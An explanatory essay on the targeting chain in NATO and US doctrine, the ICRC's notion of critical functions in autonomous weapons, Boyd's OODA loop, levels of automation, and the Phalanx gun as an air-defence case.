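# Critical functions in weapon targeting and the OODA loop

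## What a targeting chain is and which of its functions are called critical

A targeting chain, which soldiers also call the kill chain, is the sequence of steps through which an armed force finds a possible target, decides whether to attack it, attacks it and checks the result. For most of history people performed every step. Weapons and software now perform some of them, and much of the legal and diplomatic argument about autonomous weapons concerns which ones. The argument centres on identifying a target (establishing what a detected person or object is), selecting it (choosing it for attack) and attacking it, which military writers usually call engaging it. Lawyers and diplomats call these the critical functions, a phrase that comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an organisation that promotes the law protecting people in war.

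Two public manuals, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describe in detail how armed forces ordinarily choose targets, with or without autonomous weapons. Both distinguish deliberate targeting, which planners do in advance, from dynamic targeting, which staff do during operations against targets that turn up too late for the plan. NATO exempts close combat from the procedure, so a soldier returning fire does not go through it.

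### Deliberate targeting

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know exist and have time to study. In NATO, it starts when the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political governing body, approves broad sets of targets. The commander of the joint task force then works out which objectives attacks on those sets should serve.

Intelligence staff next build a file on each candidate that records what it is, where it is, what it does and why it matters to the adversary. The candidate stays on a candidate target list until it is validated. Intelligence staff check the accuracy of the file, and a validation board then decides whether the target fits the commander's objectives and whether the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may use violence) permit action against it. The commander or a delegate chairs the board, supported by operations officers,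 intelligence officers and a legal adviser. Valid targets go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if an attack would have to meet special conditions. Protected sites go onto a no-strike list.

Validating a target does not authorise an attack on it. Analysts must still work out which weapon would produce the desired effect and how much it might harm nearby civilians. The commander then ranks the nominated targets and approves a joint prioritised target list, which NATO treats as a formal order to the subordinate air, land and maritime commands. Those commands plan the missions and carry them out. Afterwards, intelligence staff estimate the damage, and operations staff assess whether the munitions worked as intended.

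The international lawyer Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that different people select a target in stages, rather than in a single act. He reads the NATO procedure as a series of filters that reduce a large pool of candidates to a few. The council applies a political filter, planners apply an operational one, analysts ask whether they know enough, and lawyers ask whether an attack would be lawful. This description seems right, and it complicates any claim that a weapon "selects its own targets". A weapon that compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a vehicle performs a step near the end of the process, after people have chosen the kind of vehicle, the area and the time.

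### Dynamic targeting

Some targets cannot be scheduled in advance. A mobile missile launcher may come out of hiding for an hour, or a patrol may discover a command post that was not on any target list. Staff handle such cases through dynamic targeting, normally within the current 24-hour period of operations.

Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in the time available for planning. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating them with fixed and mobile targets, since planners can include most mobile targets in a deliberate plan if they learn of them early enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort targets into four kinds on the same principle. Scheduled targets have a set time of attack. On-call targets have a planned attack but no set time, because the force still has to locate them. Staff plan these attacks deliberately and usually carry them out dynamically. Unscheduled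 targets are known, but planners did not pick them for the current cycle. Unanticipated targets are those nobody expected to find.

The usual list of steps for dynamic targeting is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess, or F2T2EA. The wording goes back to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the remark became an unofficial Air Force slogan, to which "engage" and "assess" were later added.

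In the *find* step, an aircraft's sensor pod, a radar warning receiver or a special forces team detects something, and intelligence staff judge whether it deserves attention. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call such a detection an emerging target. Staff may recognise it as a target already in the plan, continue dynamic targeting, pass it to the deliberate planners, keep looking, or discard it.

In the *fix* step, staff identify the object and determine its exact location. They concentrate sensors on it, often using one sensor to point another, and estimate how long it will remain open to attack. NATO assigns coordinate measurement to people with a specific certification, because a weapon that flies to coordinates will hit whatever is there.

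*Track* means following the target from then until after the attack. Surveillance crews do this so that nobody confuses the target with a similar object, and they also watch how civilians live and move around it.

The fourth step, called *target*, includes the decision to attack. Staff choose a weapon, check the proposed attack against the rules of engagement and the limits on collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property), and make sure friendly forces are out of the way. They then ask a commander who holds target engagement authority for final approval. NATO wants this authority delegated to the lowest practical level, although political considerations can keep it near the top of the command. A member state may also insist on approving the use of its own aircraft, whatever the NATO commander decides.

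The unit that receives the order carries out the *engage* step while others monitor the strike. In the *assess* step, analysts compare the strike's effect with the intended effect and recommend a second attack if the first failed. NATO adds an *exploit* step between *engage* and *assess* for taking advantage of opportunities that the strike creates.

Staff do not always take these steps one at a time or in separate places. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete everything from detection to assessment on its own, with a much shorter approval process. They also note that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing mostly require surveillance, while the target and engage steps require labour, forces and decisions. Identification belongs to the first group, although the functions one might call critical seem at first to belong to the second.

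### Where positive identification falls

Forces must positively identify a target before attacking it. NATO defines positive identification as recognition based on observation and analysis, using sight, electronic emissions, transponders that distinguish friend from foe, or biometric data. It must provide "reasonable certainty" that the target, defined by its function and location, is a valid military objective.

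This goes beyond identifying an object as, for example, a truck. Establishing that the truck is a valid military objective also requires judging how it is used and how the law applies. A machine might be good at identifying trucks but have no sound basis for making those judgements.

In the American manual, positive identification is an output of the fix step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also use the term combat identification for a characterisation accurate enough to support a decision to engage. A force must have this before it attacks. In NATO's process, staff also identify the object in the fix step, and those who track it are responsible for maintaining the identification. The commander sets the minimum standard for urgent targets, and authorising a strike on a target in a city may require data from several sensors.

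The order is different in deliberate targeting, where analysts may have identified a building long before the attack and a board may have validated it. The crew must still acquire positive identification shortly before engaging, to establish, as Sari puts it, that what they are about to hit is the validated target. Identification therefore happens more than once in the chain, first to catch errors about what a building is for, and later to catch a crew looking at the wrong one.

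### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, governs these choices. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Some objects, such as warships and military radars, are military by nature. Others, such as a bridge or a school, become military objectives only through their use or intended use, and their status can change. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, although NATO's members disagree about what counts as taking a direct part. When it is unclear whether a normally civilian object contributes to military action, NATO doctrine is to presume that it does not, but the United States recorded a reservation against that presumption when the alliance issued the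 doctrine in 2021.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Analysts can estimate likely casualties with software and tables, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that a mechanical or numerical process alone cannot settle the decision, and NATO describes its estimates as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it.

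Precautions are the practical measures that the other two rules depend on. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, must choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, given the information reasonably available. The duty to cancel depends on someone being able to notice a change and act on it, which is one reason the time between launch and impact matters so much.

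### Why the ICRC singled out some functions

The ICRC's use of the term "critical functions" dates from its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in March 2014. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of a second meeting with representatives of 20 states, explains the reasoning. Machines had already been doing parts of the targeting process for some time. All three speakers in the session on definitions agreed that no clear line separates an "automated" weapon from an "autonomous" one, and one pointed out that both operate without human intervention after someone has switched them on. A definition based on technical sophistication would therefore have had no obvious boundary.

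The ICRC based its definition on the human's role instead. Its working definition of an autonomous weapon system was "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It understood selecting broadly, to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as well as choosing. Attacking covered using force against a target, neutralising it, damaging it or destroying it. (Diplomats later argued over whether to list "identify" separately.)

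According to the ICRC, the critical functions raise the same questions: whether the weapon can select and attack targets in a way that respects humanitarian law, whether anyone can attribute responsibility to a person or a state if something goes wrong, and whether it is ethically acceptable for a machine to perform these functions at all. An autopilot on a surveillance aircraft does not ordinarily raise these questions because, although a crash may kill people, the autopilot does not choose whom to attack.

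The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, keeps this approach and explains the mechanism more fully. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or radio signals. If the measurements match a stored target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon uses force. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. In the ICRC's view, that person must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, which is feasible only if the area, duration and kinds of target are tightly limited.

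Under this definition of autonomy, crude devices can qualify while advanced ones do not. A landmine qualifies because whoever or whatever comes along can trigger its fuze. A missile that steers itself for hundreds of kilometres to a building chosen by a planner does not. Software that recommends targets to an officer does not qualify either, because it applies no force, although it may do much of the identification.

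Tracking is harder to classify. The ICRC's 2016 definition included it in selection, but the ICRC's later paper excludes "locking on" to a predefined target. These positions are consistent if the classification depends on who chose the target. A seeker that keeps its aim on a tank picked by a gunner is carrying out a human choice. When a weapon tracks several vehicles to decide which to strike, the tracking is part of selection. Damage assessment is normally not a critical function because it comes after the use of force. But if a weapon used its own assessment to launch a second strike, that assessment would be part of selecting a target.

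Some participants at the 2016 meeting thought the definition too broad for regulation because it includes existing weapons that states consider lawful. The ICRC replied that it was not using the definition to establish a prohibition, and that studying weapons already in service would help show where limits belonged. It now wants a treaty on autonomous weapons as it defines them, but proposes to ban only unpredictable systems and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

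The other objection was that the definition might focus attention too narrowly. One speaker accepted that selecting and attacking targets were critical but held that the human role elsewhere in the process also affects whether a weapon is legally acceptable. The ICRC's report gives the example of a ground robot that is strictly limited in what it may attack but completely free to choose its route. It could drive through a village and cause civilian damage there, even though navigation is not a critical function. The term is therefore best read as marking where the question of who decides to use force arises, rather than every place where automation can be dangerous or unlawful.

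### Human in, on and out of the loop

People often classify weapons by a human's role in a decision "loop", an idea usually associated with US Air Force officer John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one approves attacks or supervises the weapon once it is active.

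By these labels, most current autonomous weapons have a human on the loop. The ICRC finds that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene, and that armed forces mostly use them against objects such as incoming missiles in places without civilians. Mines are an exception. The value of supervision depends on how much time the operator has, and participants at the 2016 meeting asked whether fast defensive systems left a supervisor enough time.

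The labels become misleading when people apply one of them to a whole weapon. One example is Trophy, a protective system for tanks described in the ICRC's report. The crew drive the tank and switch the system on. Its radar then detects an approaching rocket, its computer calculates whether the rocket will hit the vehicle, and if so the system fires a burst of small metal balls to destroy the rocket. The crew are in the loop for movement and activation but at most on the loop for selecting and attacking the rocket, so neither "human-operated" nor "autonomous" accurately describes the whole vehicle.

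People can also disagree about what approval covers. A speaker at the same meeting described a gun system that defends military bases against rockets and mortars, and detects, tracks, selects and attacks with some autonomy. He argued that the commander still decides to attack, because the commander chooses when to activate the system and can shut it off. Someone who thinks a decision to attack is about a particular object would say that the commander has authorised a class of attacks and the system picks the individual targets. Both descriptions fit the same facts, which is partly why delegates at that meeting could not agree whether to call such weapons highly automated, semi-autonomous or autonomous.

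Less attention goes to the reverse case, in which a person is in the loop for the attack but not for identifying the target. Suppose an officer must approve every strike, but software has found the object, classified it as a rocket launcher and passed on the coordinates. Unless the officer has the time and means to examine the evidence behind the classification, the software has in practice identified the target alone.

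## How a decision to strike divides into observing, orienting, deciding and acting

Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting is usually called the OODA loop. Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot who later advised the Pentagon, began using the phrase in the 1970s to describe how people and organisations make decisions against an opponent. People who write about autonomous weapons often treat the four stages as four jobs, each of which could go to a person or a machine. This is a reasonable first approximation, but Boyd moved away from a strict sequence, and a military strike involves many people who each go through all four stages in their own work.

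### Boyd's loop

Boyd flew at the very end of the Korean War and then taught at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School for six years. After retiring in 1975, he read military history, working backwards from the Second World War to Sun Tzu, and turned what he knew about air combat into a general theory of conflict. He presented this theory in briefings and published very little. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), which Air University Press issued about two decades after his death, reproduces his briefing slides.

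Boyd's theory began with fighter aircraft. He wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy quickly, so that its pilot could switch from one manoeuvre to another before the opponent adjusted. He called these switches fast transients. In a slide from *Patterns of Conflict*, his longest briefing, he generalised the idea, saying that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than one's adversaries or, "better yet", get inside their loop of observation, orientation, decision and action. He reasoned that opponents who face rapid, unpredictable changes become confused because they cannot form a mental picture that fits them. His examples include the German blitzkrieg of 1940 and the combat between American F-86s and MiG-15s over Korea.

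Boyd did not write down what the loop was for about twenty years. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* reports that he was still describing it as a linear process in 1989. Early in 1995 he sent a pencil draft to Chet Richards, a collaborator, and asked him to turn it into a computer graphic. In Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), Richards recalls that most of their exchanges were about the arrows inside the orientation box. By his count, five of the 319 slides Boyd had made before this last briefing used the phrase "OODA loop" on its own, and none defined it.

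Boyd called the result a sketch. It has four main parts, labelled clearly in *Errata*, Air University Press' corrected printing of the diagram. *Observation* takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and the effects of one's own actions. *Orientation* means making sense of all this. Boyd gave it five elements, each connected to all the others: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", which means drawing ideas from different fields and combining them into new ones. He also labelled *decision* "hypothesis" and *action* "test". In this sense, a decision to bomb a truck because it carries a missile is a hypothesis, and what happens when the bomb lands is evidence for or against it.

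Boyd's *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026), a posthumous edition of a 1987 briefing, describes orientation as the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. An analyst who has studied missile units for years may recognise a launcher in an image where a newcomer sees a crane. After a week of warnings about launchers, the same analyst may also mistake something else for one.

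Arrows in the sketch carry information from observation to orientation, then to decision and action. Other arrows run back to observation from the decision, the action and the surroundings that the action has changed. A shortcut called "implicit guidance and control" also runs from orientation straight to observation and to action, as Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* points out. People's existing beliefs steer where they look and can lead them to act without an explicit decision, as when a driver brakes for a child in the road. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, treats this shortcut as the normal route in a fight, where most actions should flow directly from orientation without written or detailed verbal orders. This is possible only if people have practised until their responses are intuitive.

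Reserving the "decide" stage for a person may not keep a human in the loop, because in Boyd's sketch a well-trained pilot may go from seeing an aircraft to shooting at it without a separate decision. Armed forces add an explicit approval step to the targeting chain so that someone with authority checks the strike against the law and the rules of engagement. Boyd's theory neither requires this approval nor provides a way to determine who should give it.

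On the OODA diagram, a weapon that fires when its sensors match a stored target profile looks rather like a pilot acting on implicit guidance. In both cases, someone formed the pattern beforehand, and a match triggers the action. However, a pilot who notices something odd about the aircraft ahead can immediately revise their view of it, using whatever else they know, while a fixed profile stays the same until someone reprograms it. A weapon that revised its own profile in flight would be more like the pilot, but the person who activated it would know even less about what it might hit.

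Armed forces dropped most of this detail when they adopted the loop. According to Polk's *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, most of the US services used only the four-step model, to describe command and control, while the Marine Corps accepted the fuller theory. People who talk about automating the loop also usually mean the four-step model.

### A crewed strike on a mobile missile launcher

The strike below targets a mobile launcher, a truck that carries a missile out of hiding, raises it, fires it and drives away. The strike and its times are invented, but the steps and roles follow the NATO and American manuals. The force has a surveillance drone flown by a crew on the ground, a two-seat strike aircraft already in the air, and an operations centre.

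**Find (4 minutes).** A radar aircraft reports a large vehicle leaving a wood at night. The intelligence analyst on duty has the radar track, a map and earlier reports of a missile unit in the area. The analyst decides that the vehicle deserves a closer look and asks for the drone.

**Fix (12 minutes).** The drone's sensor operator points an infrared camera at the vehicle. The picture shows a long truck with eight wheels and a cylinder on its back, which could be a launcher, a fuel tanker or a decoy. The analyst compares the wheel spacing, the cab and the vehicles travelling with it against reference images and concludes that it is a launcher. A certified specialist measures its coordinates. The analyst is responsible for the identification and for estimating how long the truck will stay.

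**Track (throughout).** The drone crew keep the camera on the truck and watch the surroundings, including a farmhouse 200 metres away with a light on. If the truck drives under trees and a truck comes out the other side, the crew must judge whether it is the same one.

**Target (9 minutes).** A weapons specialist proposes a bomb, and an analyst estimates what the blast would do to the farmhouse. A legal adviser comments on the proposal, and operations staff check that no friendly troops are nearby. All of this goes to the commander who holds target engagement authority. The commander spends two minutes asking how certain the identification is and whether anyone has left the farmhouse. The commander must then judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the missile before it is launched. The commander approves the attack and is responsible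 for that decision.

The engage step takes 11 minutes. The strike aircraft flies to the area. The weapon systems officer in the back seat finds the truck with the aircraft's own camera and checks with the drone crew that they are both looking at the same vehicle. The two aircrew must judge whether the scene still matches what the commander approved. If a car has pulled up beside the truck, they should hold off and report it. Otherwise they release the bomb and keep a laser on the truck to guide it. For part of the fall, they can still divert the bomb by moving the laser to open ground.

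**Assess.** The drone crew film the wreck, and analysts judge whether the missile burned with the truck. They may recommend a second attack, which the commander would have to approve.

The strike takes 36 minutes from detection to impact. Several people contribute to the decision, and none of them has all the information. The commander weighs the missile's importance but relies on other people's account of what the truck is. The aircrew see the truck for themselves but rely on the commander's view that destroying it justifies the risk to the farmhouse. A mistake by the analyst in the *fix* step could go unnoticed in every later check, because the lawyer, the commander and the crew all start from the analyst's conclusion.

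### Where the loop and the targeting chain do not match

The strike fits Boyd's four stages roughly as follows.

| OODA stage | F2T2EA step | In the launcher strike | Critical function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Find, track, and the sensing in fix | Radar and cameras pick up the truck and its surroundings | Identifying begins; selecting too, in the wide sense |
| Orient | The analysis in fix, and the checks in target | The analyst concludes that the truck is a launcher; staff estimate the harm to the farmhouse | Identifying; selecting in the wide sense |
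| Decide | The approval in target | The commander approves the attack | Selecting, in the narrow sense of choosing |
| Act | Engage | The crew release and guide the bomb | Attacking |
| Observe again | Assess | Analysts examine the wreck | None, unless the result leads to a second attack |

The table separates the stages of a strike more neatly than they separate in practice, and its biggest problem is the word "selecting". In the ICRC's wide sense, selection includes observing, orienting and deciding. In the narrow sense, it covers only the commander's choice. Two readers could therefore interpret a rule that "a person must select the target" very differently. One might accept software that finds and classifies every launcher in a region, as long as a commander picks from the results. The other would say that the software was already doing most of the selecting.

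Each step also contains smaller loops. In the *fix* step, the sensor operator sees a blurred cylinder, suspects a water tank, decides to look from the other side and turns the drone. That is a complete cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting within what the table calls observing. The aircrew go through another in the last minutes of the *engage* step, when they look at the truck, compare it with the description, and choose whether to release the bomb. So a statement such as "the machine observes and the human decides" is incomplete, because a machine that observes well has to make many decisions about where to look and what to ignore.

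Boyd's "act" is also broader than the ICRC's "attack", because it includes actions such as turning a camera as well as applying force. Letting a drone choose its own flight path to get a better view automates an action but not a critical function, although that view might affect the identification.

The British officer Jim Storr, quoted by Richards, objected to the loop for a related reason. An army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and apparently 24 to execute it, so its loop should last at least 36 hours, but divisions in the Gulf War reacted much faster. Storr concluded that armies observe, orient and act continuously, that they make decisions only occasionally, and that "There is no OODA loop." His arithmetic is a good argument against a single loop that an organisation must finish before starting again. It has less force against Boyd's sketch, in which observation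 never stops and action does not always wait for a decision, and very little against the view that a division contains thousands of loops of different lengths. But that view makes the model harder to use. If everybody in the chain has a loop, asking whether a human is "in the loop" is not informative until someone specifies whose loop it is and what it controls.

### Measuring automation stage by stage

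Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms face a similar problem, because a system can automate one part of a job heavily and another not at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation from low to high: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. These stages resemble observe, orient, decide and act, but they come from a simplified account of how one person processes information, not from a theory of conflict.

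For the decision stage the model uses a scale of ten levels:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if a person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
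9. It acts and informs the person only if the computer so decides.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Systems up to level 5 have a human in the loop, because a person still has to approve the action. Level 6 systems have a human on the loop. Level 7 could also count as on the loop if the person learns early enough to stop what the machine has started. Above level 7, any supervision is mostly nominal.

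Descriptions of the other three stages are rougher. In information acquisition, a system with low automation might be a camera that its operator points, while one with high automation might filter the pictures so that the operator never sees most of them. In analysis, a system with low automation might project a truck's path on a map, while one with high automation might combine shape, heat and movement into a single assessment. In implementation, the level depends on how much of the physical work the machine does.

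The next table gives scores for the launcher strike and for a variant in which recognition software searches the region and identifies the truck. The scores are judgements, and someone else might set them slightly higher or lower.

| Stage | Crewed strike | The same strike with recognition software |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Medium: sensors collect the data, and people direct them | High: software scans the region and displays only likely launchers |
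| Information analysis | Low: an analyst interprets the picture | High: software labels the truck a launcher and gives a confidence score |
| Decision selection | Level 1: staff propose the attack and the commander chooses | Level 1: staff propose the attack and the commander chooses |
| Action implementation | Medium: the crew release the bomb, which steers itself to the laser spot | Medium: the crew release the bomb, which steers itself to the laser spot |

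The two strikes get the same score at the decision stage and differ only in the two stages before it. The scores may understate the change, because heavy automation early in a chain can restrict a later choice that looks entirely human. If the software displays only 5 of the 200 trucks in the region, the commander can choose only among those 5. The software has in effect narrowed the options, which would be level 3 at the decision stage, but the table records it under acquisition.

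Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge automation mainly by its effects on the people who work with it, including their mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Complacency is close to what later sections call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In the launcher case, the software would reduce the analyst's workload. But an analyst who no longer searches the region may not know what ordinary night traffic looks like there, and after a year of approving labels may have trouble telling a tanker from a launcher unaided. The secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions. A 2% error rate might be excellent in a program that sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable in one that chooses trucks to bomb.

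The model has critics within its own field. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the human-factors researcher Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that this leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. An operations centre in which a dozen people share one decision under time pressure is surely a complex system. The stages and levels are therefore safer for recording who does what than for predicting how well people will do it. For example, the model gives a commander's approval the same score whether it follows twenty minutes of questions or a two-second glance at a screen.

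### Whether the faster loop wins

A common military argument for taking people out of these functions is that they are too slow. In a fight between similar forces, the side that completes its loop sooner acts while the other is still trying to understand the situation. Machines collect and compare data faster than people do, so on this argument people become the slowest part of the loop, and a force that keeps them there will lose to one that does not. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) describes the belief that AI-assisted teams will win by acting faster as conventional thinking, and criticises it.

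The argument is worth taking seriously, partly because Boyd gave it some support. Richards writes that Boyd never claimed that going through a loop more quickly gave a decisive advantage. That seems too strong, because the slide in *Patterns of Conflict* recommends a faster tempo "in order to win". Speed can also matter for reasons that do not depend on Boyd. Someone who needs ten seconds to approve a shot cannot protect a ship from a missile five seconds away. If a force has more imagery than its analysts can examine, most of it may go unexamined without software. A government that keeps people in the chain also cannot be sure that its opponent will do the same.

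White (2026), of the US Army War College, thinks urgency is already changing the loop, and describes three stages. First, software combines many sensor feeds into one picture, merging observing and orienting into near-instant recognition. It then begins to predict what the enemy might do next. In the third stage, which White calls "predict-act", events move so fast that deciding becomes the bottleneck, so the system predicts a single outcome, attaches a confidence score to it and acts if the score passes a preset threshold. A person sets the conditions for action in advance instead of deciding each case. White gives automated air defence as an example already in service.

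The benefit of removing a person from a strike depends on which step causes the delay. Suppose the launcher stays in place for *W* minutes after the radar first detects it, and the force needs *T* minutes from detection to impact. The strike can succeed only if *T* ≤ *W*. Automating a step that saves *d* minutes changes the result only when *T* − *d* ≤ *W* < *T*. In the invented strike, *T* is 36 minutes and the commander's deliberation takes 2. Automating the commander's decision would therefore help only if the launcher left at least 34 but less than 36 minutes after detection. With or without automation, the force would hit a launcher that stayed for an hour and miss one that left after 20 minutes. Keeping the aircraft closer might save more time than automating the approval.

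Nobody knows *W* in advance, so any time saved slightly raises the chance of success. But the two minutes also give the commander a chance to discover a mistake, and a force usually seems to have little reason to give that up for so small a gain. The trade-off is different in last-second missile defence, where a person's approval could take longer than all the other steps combined. The *fix* step takes 12 minutes in this example, so automating identification could save much more time than automating the decision. The pressure for speed may therefore be greatest in identification, which a rule that "a human makes the final decision" does not protect.

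Boyd's account of why speed works also weakens the general argument. He aimed to disorient the opponent, and speed was one way to do it. A later slide in *Patterns of Conflict*, which Richards reproduces, explains operating inside an adversary's loop as acting "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". A force can gain time by deceiving its opponent as well as by acting faster. Price (2023) similarly argues in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* that uncertainty and doubt slow the opponent's orientation and worsen its decisions, even if they never cause panic. A force that acts very fast on a wrong picture of the world causes itself the disorientation that Boyd wanted to cause the enemy.

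Boyd was also sceptical of technical fixes. *Organic Design for Command and Control* opens with a list of American command failures, including the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran, and criticises institutions for responding with more sensors, computers and communications. Boyd wanted leaders and subordinates to share experiences until they understood situations in similar ways and could cooperate without spelling everything out. This shows that he did not think of people as a delay to remove, though it does not prove that he would have opposed modern AI, which he was not writing about.

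Some historical evidence supports giving this much weight to orientation. Grant Hammond, who edited the *Discourse*, writes in its introduction that the American kill ratio against MiGs was 10 to 1 in Korea but closer to 1 to 1 in Vietnam. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, reports that the Sparrow air-to-air missile succeeded less than 12% of the time in Vietnam. In 1969 the US Navy set up the Top Gun programme to give pilots realistic combat training, and Raska credits it with dramatically improving performance. Better-trained pilots may well have decided faster, but because they understood what they were seeing. This evidence is only suggestive, since other things probably changed over the same years. Richards also cites a 2004 study by Stephen Biddle, which found that the more technologically advanced force has won only about half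 of military engagements since 1900. That finding has little bearing on decision speed in particular, but it should make people cautious about assuming that better machines decide battles.

Raska worries that automating the loop would push aside orientation, its most important part. Software trained on old data might speed up sense-making but add new confusion, as several AI systems of varying reliability each reinterpret the same events. A reader who replied to White's article objected that a fused sensor picture improves observation, not orientation. The reader added that experienced commanders do more than match patterns. They notice when something they expected is missing, imagine how a plan could fail, and work out a causal explanation of the situation. In the launcher strike, an analyst might wonder why a missile crew would park beside a lit farmhouse, but a program trained only to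 recognize the shape of launchers would not flag the location as odd.

The four-step model also has no obvious place for waiting. The commander might let the launcher drive on, either to get it away from the farmhouse or to follow it to a depot with ten more. Richards notes that participants in insurgencies and other long wars often slow down deliberately to create better conditions for later action, and that a well-known paper on car design found that delaying decisions could produce better cars faster. Hammond, in his introduction to the *Discourse*, describes rapidity as the ability to control tempo, which includes knowing when to slow down. Daniels similarly argues that the best moment to act depends on what the adversary is doing, and that a force could go through its own loop so quickly that it loses touch with the adversary's.

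The argument from speed also mostly leaves out the planning that comes before a strike. A faster final decision does not correct a bad target list, and could lead the force to strike everything on the list before anyone notices the errors.

Command also involves many people. Daniels doubts that a model of one pilot fighting another scales up to a large force, in which operators work through loops of different lengths and depend on each other's results. If a headquarters produces recommendations ten times faster but the legal adviser works at the same speed, the recommendations wait in a queue or the legal review becomes superficial. The criticism is fair to the four-step version but less fair to Boyd, who spent a whole briefing on how commanders and subordinates could act together. His solution was a shared orientation built through common experience. It is unclear how a person and a machine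 could have one, since an Israeli general quoted in *Organic Design* insisted on looking into his subordinates' eyes and listening to their tone of voice, and a commander cannot do either with a program.

Speed can be dangerous even when each side's system works as its designers intended. Daniels cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which machine decision-making sped up escalation and the machines had difficulty responding to de-escalatory signals as people might have. A wargame is weak evidence about a real crisis, but the mechanism is plausible. White compares such escalation to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another erased roughly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. He fears that a faulty sensor or a deliberate deception could start a similar spiral between two nuclear-armed states with predict-act systems.

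White would let the change continue, but he wants commanders to require near-certainty before a machine acts in a tense crisis and to accept lower confidence in fast-moving defensive operations. He also wants specialist teams to try to fool their own systems, and staff to reconstruct a machine's reasoning by hand at random intervals. These precautions are sensible, but a confidence threshold helps only if the score reflects how likely the machine is to be right in the case at hand. A recognition program that has never seen a new kind of fuel tanker might label it a launcher with 97% confidence, and raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would not prevent the strike.

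## Air defence: Phalanx, the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

Defence against incoming missiles offers the strongest argument for automating the critical functions, because a missile may arrive within a minute of first appearing. Air defence has also produced some well-documented mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was tracking an airliner accurately on radar when its crew mistook the plane for a fighter and shot it down. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British and an American aircraft after their software classified both as missiles. These cases allow a comparison between human and software errors in identifying targets.

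### A gun that completes the chain by itself

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles that get past their other weapons. According to the US Navy's *MK 15*, a fact file last updated in 2021, it is the only close-in weapon in service that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess a kill on its own. This list is nearly the same as F2T2EA, except that it doesn't include approval.

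The gun's radar searches the area around the ship and detects moving objects. A computer then evaluates whether each object is a threat. Radar measures properties such as range, direction and speed, so the target profile may be little more than "something fast is coming towards the ship". This test is much cruder than positive identification, and the computer might mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat if it flew at the ship in the same way.

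If an object passes, the gun tracks it closely, predicts where it will be when the bullets arrive, and fires at 4,500 rounds a minute, a rate that would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. The system then assesses whether it has destroyed the target. An older fact sheet, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, also lists ceasing fire among the automatic functions. Damage assessment is part of selection here, because the system's assessment determines whether the gun keeps firing or is free to attack another target.

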